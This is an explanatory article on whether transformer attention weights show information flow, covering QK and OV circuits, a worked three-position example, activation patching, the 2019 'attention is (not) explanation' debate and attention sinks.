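# Reading attention patterns as information routing in transformers

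## How attention moves information between tokens

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences, and most current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its central operation is attention. At each position in a text, the network computes weights over the positions available to it and uses them to average information from those positions. Anyone with access to the model can record these weights and plot them as a grid, with brighter cells for larger weights. The grid looks like a map of which words the network connects, and Vaswani and colleagues suggested in the 2017 paper that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Researchers have read such grids as records of information flow ever since, and have disputed for almost as long whether this is correct. Much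 of the dispute concerns the calculations that determine how a weight affects the output.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a numbered position. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with two weight matrices and a nonlinear function between them.

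Neither block overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the update from attention and $m$ the update from the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless some layer subtracts it again. By the middle of the network, the vector at a position can therefore hold a good deal of information about other tokens. A plot labels its columns with the input tokens, but a head in layer 20 that attends to the column marked "is" receives whatever has accumulated there over 19 layers, which may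 have little to do with the word "is".

Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between positions. The MLP and the normalization step that rescales vectors before each block act on each position separately. Without attention, the vector above the last word of "The Colosseum is in" would depend only on the word "in" and its place in the sentence. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". To continue the sentence with "Rome", a model has to bring information from the Colosseum's position to the last one. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) base their experiments in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* on this fact: if information from one position is critical at another,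 attention must have carried it. Hybrid models are the one exception among current designs. They replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions by carrying a summary of the past along the sequence, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Sightline*.

### What one head computes

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. The original transformer had eight per block. Each head has its own learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and computes its output at position $t$ as follows.

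1. It multiplies the residual stream at $t$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_t = W_Q x_t$. It multiplies the residual stream at every position $i$ by $W_K$ and $W_V$ to get a key, $k_i = W_K x_i$, and a value, $v_i = W_V x_i$.
2. It computes an attention score for each pair of positions, $s_{ti} = q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. It sets the score to $-\infty$ wherever $i$ is later than $t$. This is the causal mask, and it prevents a model that predicts the next token from looking ahead. Models such as BERT, which fill in missing words in a complete text, do without it.
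4. It applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1: $\alpha_{ti} = e^{s_{ti}} / \sum_j e^{s_{tj}}$. A masked position gets a weight of exactly zero.
5. It averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream at $t$.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from getting too large as $d$ grows. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where gradients nearly vanish.

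The full grid of weights $\alpha_{ti}$ for one head on one input is its attention pattern. Because steps 1 and 5 involve only matrix multiplication and addition, the whole output can be written as

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti}\, W_O W_V\, x_i , \qquad s_{ti} = \frac{x_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_i}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

An attention head's four weight matrices fall into two pairs. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, appears only in the scores and determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. An attention pattern comes entirely from the QK circuit and the softmax and contains no information about the OV circuit, so two heads with identical patterns can write entirely different things into the residual stream. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) keeps this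 division but describes both circuits in terms of features, which are directions in a model's activations that often have a recognizable meaning.

### An example with three positions

Suppose a head at some token can attend to three positions, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the weights. Suppose also that the residual stream has only two dimensions, and that the OV circuit turns the vectors at the three positions into (0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1).

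| Position | Score | Weight | Vector delivered | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 0) | (0.489, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.090) |
| Output | | | | (0.556, 0.090) |

A plot of this head would show a bright cell at position 1, which receives two thirds of the attention, but most of the output comes from position 2. Position 1 contributes less to the output than position 3, even though its attention weight is seven times as large.

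Each position contributes its weight multiplied by its transformed vector, so Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of that product instead of the weight alone. This correction matters more when the vectors differ more in length. Across the heads of BERT-base, on 992 passages from Wikipedia, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of the mean. For many tokens, then, the weight is a fair guide to the size of the contribution, and the example above is an extreme case. Elhage and colleagues use a closely related correction, scaling each weight by the length of the value vector, and describe the result as showing "how big a vector is moved from each position". Neither measure includes direction, so neither would reveal that two long vectors pointing opposite ways cancel in the sum.

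Position 1's small vector adds almost nothing to the output, but its key also helps determine how much the other positions contribute. The weights sum to 1, so more attention to one position leaves less for the rest. Raising the first score from 2 to 3 increases position 1's weight to 0.844 and shrinks the output from (0.556, 0.090) to (0.313, 0.042).

### From patterns to routes

Attention weights can be drawn as a network diagram, with one node for each position in each layer and a line, called an attention edge, from each position to every position it can read. The thickness of each edge shows its attention weight, so thicker edges appear to carry more information. Geva and colleagues describe a cell of the attention matrix as a weighted edge in this sense, and *Transformers as Graph-to-Graph Models* (Henderson, Mohammadshahi and colleagues, 2023) calls attention weights "functionally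 equivalent to graph edges". *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) treats the transformer as a network that passes messages over a fully connected graph of tokens.

The diagrams are large. For an input of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) counts 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges, nearly all of them attention edges. Several methods try to condense them. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduces attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers after adding extra weight from each position to itself to represent the residual stream. If a token puts weight 0.5 on a second token, which put weight 0.4 on a third in the layer below, that path contributes 0.2. The paper also introduces attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow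 that could pass from an input token to a given node. Both methods work from the weights and leave out the OV circuit. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) limits the term "information flow" to what the rollout calculation encodes, as distinct from the exact evolution of the model's hidden states. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) traces such a graph backwards from the prediction and keeps only the edges that an attribution measure marks as important.

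A more recent method, from *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), averages attention weights over heads and layers, discounts every path that fails to reach the answer, and ranks tokens by how much of the remaining flow passes through them. To test the ranking, the researchers masked attention to 20% of the tokens while the model Qwen3-4B-Base regenerated its solutions to school mathematics problems. Masking the highest-ranked tokens changed 45.9% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for the lowest-ranked. The ranking clearly helps distinguish tokens that matter more to the answer from those that matter less, although random masking also changed many answers. The test supports a heavily processed score, not raw attention weights, which Dong and colleagues themselves judge insufficient for this purpose.

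A small change in the vector at position $s$ can affect a head's output at a later position $t$ through the value or the key at $s$. Both effects are multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_{ts}$, so the change has no first-order effect on that output when the weight is zero. Applying this layer by layer, Xu and colleagues show that a stretch of input can influence the output, to first order, only if a chain of attention edges connects them, though such a chain doesn't guarantee influence. The chain may run through intermediate positions, so the lack of a direct edge doesn't rule out influence. They checked the proofs in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

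They also prove that the converse fails. A head can attend heavily to an input that the output never uses, and a small weight does not show that an input is irrelevant. In the worked example, if the third vector were (0, 20) instead of (0, 1), its weight of 0.090 would deliver 1.80, more than three times what the first two positions deliver together. A softmax without masking never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the theorem seldom rules anything out on a real input. Xu and colleagues needed labelled examples to learn which heads' weights indicate that the output uses an input. With the threshold set to miss about 1% of the inputs that reached the output, their trained tool correctly discarded between 43.9% and 65.6% of those that did not. On these figures, attention weights are useful evidence, although much of the unused input still passed the filter.

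### Measuring what the output depends on

To find out whether a head matters, researchers change something inside the model and measure how the prediction changes. At the end of the network, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which produces one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling by normalization. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use this to calculate what each head contributes directly to the logit of a given token.

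The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of one candidate token minus the logit of another. Suppose the first coordinate of the output in the example is added to the logit for "Rome" and the second to the logit for "Paris". The head then raises the "Rome" logit by 0.556 and the "Paris" logit by 0.090. This shifts the logit difference by 0.466 in favour of "Rome", which multiplies the odds of "Rome" over "Paris" by about 1.6. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged.

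Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit difference to probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, and any damage that makes the model less certain may cause that. In an experiment on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that MLP outputs at the last token of a sentence's subject looked considerably more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

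The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which in the example removes the full 0.466. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, so whatever the head adds regardless of input stays in place. If that average were (0.3, 0.1), the head would still contribute 0.2 after ablation, and its measured effect would be 0.266. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly better justified because zero is not a special activation value, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push a model into states that never occur in normal use.

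Activation patching, which is more selective, replaces an internal value with the value from a run on a different input. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest running the model on "The Louvre is in" and saving the activations, then running it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with its saved value. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that activation carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a building, so patching parts of the model that handle only those shared features has no effect.

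Patching can also separate what a head moves from where it attends. If we keep the example's attention weights fixed and replace the vector from position 2, (2, 0), with (0, 2) from another input, the output becomes (0.067, 0.579) and the logit difference falls from 0.466 to −0.513. The head's output now favours "Paris", although its attention plot has not changed.

The direction of a patch affects what it can establish. Inserting an activation from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while inserting an original activation into the altered run tests whether it was sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can disagree, for example when either of two heads is enough to produce an answer and removing one may change little. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components compensated for about 70% of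 a lost contribution. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a head has no role, and a large effect shows a role only for the prompts tested.

### Three questions to ask of a head

The attention pattern directly shows where a head attends. Identifying what the head moves requires examining the OV circuit, or at least the vectors that the head delivers. Testing whether the model's output depends on that information generally requires an intervention, because later layers determine the effect of what the head writes.

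In the example, the position that gets the most attention, the position that contributes the most, and the position that affects the prediction can all be different. The head attends mostly to position 1, but most of what it moves comes from position 2. If no later layer uses the first coordinate of the residual stream, the contribution from position 2 has no effect on the prediction. Only the contribution from position 3 does, even though position 3 has the smallest attention weight.

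## Attention heatmaps in text classifiers: the dispute over explanation

Attention heatmaps are older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a translation system built from recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and pass a running state from each word to the next. Earlier systems of this kind compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences grew longer. The new system kept one vector for each source word. For every word of the translation, it computed new attention weights over those vectors and used the weighted average. Among models trained on English–French sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

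Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the attention weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other. Most bright cells lay on the diagonal because the two languages largely share a word order. The departures from the diagonal also made sense. In translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the model aligned "zone" with "Area", then "économique" with "Economic" and "européenne" with "European". They concluded that the grid shows which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word".

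Anyone who knows both languages can check whether such a grid links words that translate each other. Even in translation, the match is imperfect. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) compares attention with conventional word alignments and attributes many of the differences to attention on context words that influence the translation.

There is no comparable way to check a text classifier's heatmap. The classifier gives a whole text one label, such as "negative" for a film review, and the heatmap shades each word by its attention weight. Many researchers nevertheless took the darkest words to be the reason for the label.

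### Jain and Wallace's experiments

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation. In one example, their classifier scored a film review at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The heatmap highlighted "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time", which looks like a good reason for a negative label. They then found a different set of attention weights that highlighted "was" and still gave a score of 0.01.

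Their main model was a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions) followed by a single attention layer. The model makes a prediction in three steps.

1. The BiLSTM produces a vector $h_t$, called a hidden state, for each word. Because the network runs in both directions, each hidden state can carry information from every word in the text.
2. The attention layer computes a score for each hidden state and applies a softmax to get the weights $\alpha_t$.
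3. The classifier averages the hidden states with these weights and computes $\hat{y} = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\big)$, where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the prediction.

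They compared the attention weights with two measures of importance. The gradient measure is how fast the output changes as a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output after deleting the word. For each text, they computed the Kendall correlation between attention and each importance measure, which depends only on how the two rank the words. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

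The table gives average correlations for six of their datasets. Each cell has two figures, one per class. The last column is for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so no hidden state contains information about other words.

| Dataset and task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentiment of sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
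| IMDB: sentiment of film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups: baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News: world or business | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes: diagnosis from hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia: acute or chronic | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

The calculation of the gradient helps explain the difference between the encoders. With the attention weights fixed, the gradient of the classifier's raw score with respect to word $t$ is

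$$\sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.$$

If the encoder processes words separately, only the $s = t$ term of the gradient remains. The weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies that term, so the weight and the gradient tend to rise together. In a BiLSTM, word $t$ affects the output through every hidden state, and $\alpha_t$ multiplies only one of the resulting terms. Jain and Wallace likewise suspected that the low correlations came from computing weights over hidden states that mix information from several words, then displaying those weights over the original words.

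Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which could also lower the correlations. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but noted that the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance. On average, those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, except on one dataset for inference between sentences.

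Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For the film review, the change was 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, including some in which a single word had most of the attention.

They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while keeping the prediction almost the same, within 0.01 for the classification tasks. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most about 0.69. For many texts in every dataset, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Changing the weights for these patients did change the prediction, probably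 because a few words in the notes are strong evidence of diabetes.

Such weights can exist because the classifier's raw score, $\sum_t \alpha_t (\theta \cdot h_t)$, is a weighted average of one number per word, and different weights can give the same average. A prediction of 0.01 requires an average of about −4.6. If almost all the weight can move to "was" without changing the prediction, the number at "was" must itself be close to −4.6, which means the BiLSTM has already spread the evidence for a negative label to the position of an uninformative word. The same average can also come from different numbers, such as −9.2 and 0 with equal weights.

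### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but raised two objections to the adversarial search. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the assumption that a prediction has only one explanation. In their view, attention provides an explanation, and finding another does not make it false.

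Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, the first of which was whether a task needs attention at all. They retrained the classifier with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number up to 1. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, but it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes. They dropped the two news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This objection weakens the evidence from 20 Newsgroups, which has the most striking figures in the correlation table. It does not account for the rest, since the correlations on Diabetes, where attention clearly helps, are about as low as those on AG News.

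Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights hardly changed between runs on SST, but they varied widely for patients without diabetes. This makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different adversarial weights for those patients.

For the third test, they trained a whole model to act as the adversary. Its training objective rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions and for producing different attention weights, with a parameter $\lambda$ to set the balance:

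$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model, TVD measures the difference between their predictions, and KL the difference between their attention weights. Unlike the earlier search, this method has to find one set of parameters that works for every text. Even so, on all four remaining datasets, the adversary reached a divergence of at least 0.4 with an F1 score about equal to the original's.

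Beyond that point the results depended on the task. On IMDb, an adversary with a divergence of 0.691, practically the maximum, still scored 0.885, slightly better than the model with equal weights. On Diabetes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 scored only 0.690, worse than the model with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but judged that the earlier search had made it look easier than it is.

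In their last test, they supplied the attention weights to a simpler model, an MLP that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this model too. The table shows the MLP's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
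| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped more than those the MLP learned itself. The adversary's weights did much worse on three of the four datasets, but on Anemia they did as well as the BiLSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed the Anemia result to the large share of positive cases and to a few informative words that even the adversary could not avoid.

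The result is clearest on IMDb, where the adversary scored 0.905 on its own but only 0.700 when it supplied weights to the MLP, so its weights had lost information that the original weights carried. The Diabetes comparison is less clear because the adversary there had already fallen to 0.690 on its own. The test shows that the original weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not that the BiLSTM's own predictions depended on those words, which was Jain and Wallace's question.

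Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results should make anyone hesitate to look to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". In AIhub's plain-language account, *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they advised researchers to run the tests on their own models and tasks.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The two sides partly disagreed about what an explanation is for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The heatmap that highlights "waste" is highly plausible. Whether it is faithful depends on the calculation inside the model, which readers can't learn about by agreeing that "waste" is a negative word.

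Confusing convincing explanations with faithful ones can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The judge may rely on the prediction for reasons the model did not use to make it.

Asking people to rate explanations does not solve this problem. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes an experiment in which people judged whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to a prediction. The judges agreed closely with one another, which is evidence only of plausibility. In another experiment the survey describes, Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a gender bias and penalized them for putting attention on words such as pronouns. Those words disappeared from the heatmaps, but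 the classifiers continued to use them, and people who saw the heatmaps wrongly believed the models were unbiased.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system worked.

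Jacovi and Goldberg also identified the assumptions behind the two 2019 papers. Jain and Wallace assumed that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so very different heatmaps for the same decision count against attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary rests more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason the same way. Both are open to doubt, since two different calculations can give the same answer. Under these assumptions, a method is also much easier to refute than to confirm, because one counterexample is enough to refute it.

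Any explanation that people can read simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. This approach suits the Diabetes results well, because predictions were sensitive to the attention weights for patients whom the model classified as diabetic, but often not for other patients.

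### Erasing weights and the case for saliency methods

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states that the attention layer averages. This test was less demanding than comparing the weights with the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic.

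Removing the most heavily weighted item usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, as it should if attention indicates importance. But in most cases neither removal changed the decision. In the main model, which attends to the sentences of a document, this share was 84% to 90%, depending on the dataset. Redundancy explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention the subject in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

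To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should put the decisive items first, so that few removals are needed. They ranked items by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. Ranking by attention often needed fewer removals than random ranking. But in 10 of the 16 models whose encoder mixed information across words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts.

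The results depended heavily on how much the encoder mixed information between words. Models with recurrent encoders often kept the same decision until most of the items had been removed, which suggests that the encoder had spread the relevant information widely. When the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, decisions changed after fewer removals. With no encoder, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient did, or better. Two independent experiments therefore support the view that attention weights are a better guide to the input words when each vector still mainly represents its own word.

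Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the purpose of the whole debate. Most papers in it wanted to tell a model developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods exist for exactly this purpose. A simple one multiplies each word's embedding $x_i$ by the gradient of the output $f$ for the predicted class:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i.$$

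The gradient alone measures how much the output would change if the word's vector changed. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates how much the word as it stands contributes to the output. Another method, occlusion, replaces a word's embedding with zeros and measures the change in the output. These methods cover the whole calculation from input to prediction, whereas an attention weight describes one step of it. Bastings and Filippova also pointed out that it is ironic to judge attention by its agreement with gradients, because a researcher who trusts gradients enough to do that could use them instead.

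Saliency methods also have faults, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledge. Blanking out a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Bibal and colleagues report a comparison in which several established explanation methods agreed with one another only slightly. Low agreement between attention and one of these methods is therefore weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it first appears.

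Many later methods combine attention weights with gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes one, Grad-SAM, that multiplies attention weights by the positive part of their gradients, much like Serrano and Smith's product ranking. Such combinations generally work better than attention alone, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Methods based only on attention remain in use because they need less computation. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score each input token by how consistently it receives the greatest attention across layers. Their method matched the faithfulness of more complex ones with 22% less GPU memory and 30% lower latency.

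Bastings and Filippova's argument is strong for the question of which words led to a label. But a saliency score doesn't show which layer information left a word in, or which positions it passed through on the way to the output. Bastings and Filippova exempted such questions from their criticism and called the study of attention's role in a model "a perfectly justified research goal".

### What carries over to transformers

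Most of this evidence comes from models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network and one set of weights per text. Transformers also have mixed hidden states, because attention mixes information from different words. Labelling a column of a late-layer heatmap with its input word is therefore at least as risky in a transformer as in a BiLSTM.

The objection that a task may not need attention applies less well to transformer language models. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that changing the learned attention weights did little harm when a model classified a single text, but serious harm in translation and in tasks that compare two texts. In those tasks, attention also agreed better with measures of importance. A transformer language model resembles these cases because it cannot use earlier tokens without attention, although many of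 its individual heads may be unnecessary.

Different weights can also produce the same output in a transformer. Bibal and colleagues cite a proof by Brunner and colleagues that part of a head's attention has no effect on its output. Suppose a head attends to 100 positions and its value vectors have 64 dimensions. A change to the weights must meet 64 conditions to keep the output the same, and one more to keep the weights' sum at 1. That leaves at least 35 independent ways to change the 100 weights without altering the head's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the head's own queries and keys might never produce those alternative weights.

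The formula for the attention scores may also matter. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, ranked hidden states by attention weight and estimated how much information the states at each rank carried about the model's output, using many of Jain and Wallace's datasets. With a BiLSTM and additive attention, which computes scores with a small neural network, higher-ranked states were consistently more informative. Scaled dot-product attention, the type transformers use, tracked the information less well. These results are averages over whole test sets, so they do not show that the heatmap for any particular text is right.

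Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested attention in language models that predict the next token. They started from the hypothesis that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help relay context through a sentence. If attention to these function words matters, increasing it should improve the model's use of context. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function word, in every layer and head, before the softmax.

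With the largest constant, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. These increases are relative to a small average weight, and much less than 16% of all attention changed position. Dangal and Shakya then tested whether performance still degraded with distance as much as before.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.53 points at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by as much as 5.03 points, but this result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya concluded that function words help through the information in their hidden states, and that the amount of attention they receive is largely a by-product.

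The null result is less decisive than this conclusion implies. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so they could not confirm that it also occurred at 40 to 90 tokens, where most of the null results lie. A second experiment tested whether models retrieve a name less often when their attention falls off faster with distance. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Dangal and Shakya count this as evidence against a link, but attention falls off faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so the result is consistent with a link. Both models also retrieved names more successfully at longer distances, where average attention is lower. This supports their view better, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

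Adding attention is also a different test from removing it. In Dong and colleagues' masking experiment, blocking attention to highly ranked tokens changed many of a model's answers. Raising the weight on a function word may add no information beyond what the model already gets from it, even if blocking the word would do damage. Dangal and Shakya applied the same constant to every head, so gains in some heads could have been offset by disruption in others. Their results therefore concern attention averaged over a whole model, and testing whether one head's weights matter requires intervening on that head.

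## Attention sinks: large weights that move little information

In many attention heads, most of the weight goes to a token with little meaning of its own, such as a separator or the first token of the text. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, defines a sink as a token that draws a disproportionate share of attention but contributes little to the meaning of the text or to the task. The survey cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. The brightest column on a heatmap of such a model therefore usually marks a token that contributes little information.

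### Separator tokens in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, recorded the attention patterns of all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each input held two paragraphs, with a special classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators got more than half of the attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would get in a 128-token passage if the weights were even. Many heads in earlier layers favoured the classification token, and many in the last layers favoured periods and commas.

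Heads put more than 90% of a separator's attention on the separators themselves. This is evidence against the idea that a separator gathers a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read, because a separator doing that should attend broadly to the paragraph's words.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to a separator works as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. One head in layer 8 connects direct objects to their verbs. It puts its largest weight on the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, whereas always picking the word at the best fixed distance is right for 40.0%. For words that are not nouns, where this function doesn't apply, the head attends mostly to a separator. Gradients also supported the idea, because from layer 5 onwards a small change in the weight on a separator hardly changed BERT's output.

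### Measuring weight times vector

Kobayashi and colleagues explained how a head can put half its weight on a token and collect almost nothing from it. They used the measure from the background section, the length of each weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ti}\, W_O W_V x_i \rVert$, which can be small despite a large weight if $W_O W_V x_i$ is short. In the three-position example there, position 1 has the largest weight, but its weighted vector has a length of only 0.067, compared with 0.489 for position 2. Position 1 therefore has 67% of the weight but only 10% of the total length, while position 2 has 24% of the weight and 76% of the length. An attention sink shows the same mismatch as position 1, but to a greater degree.

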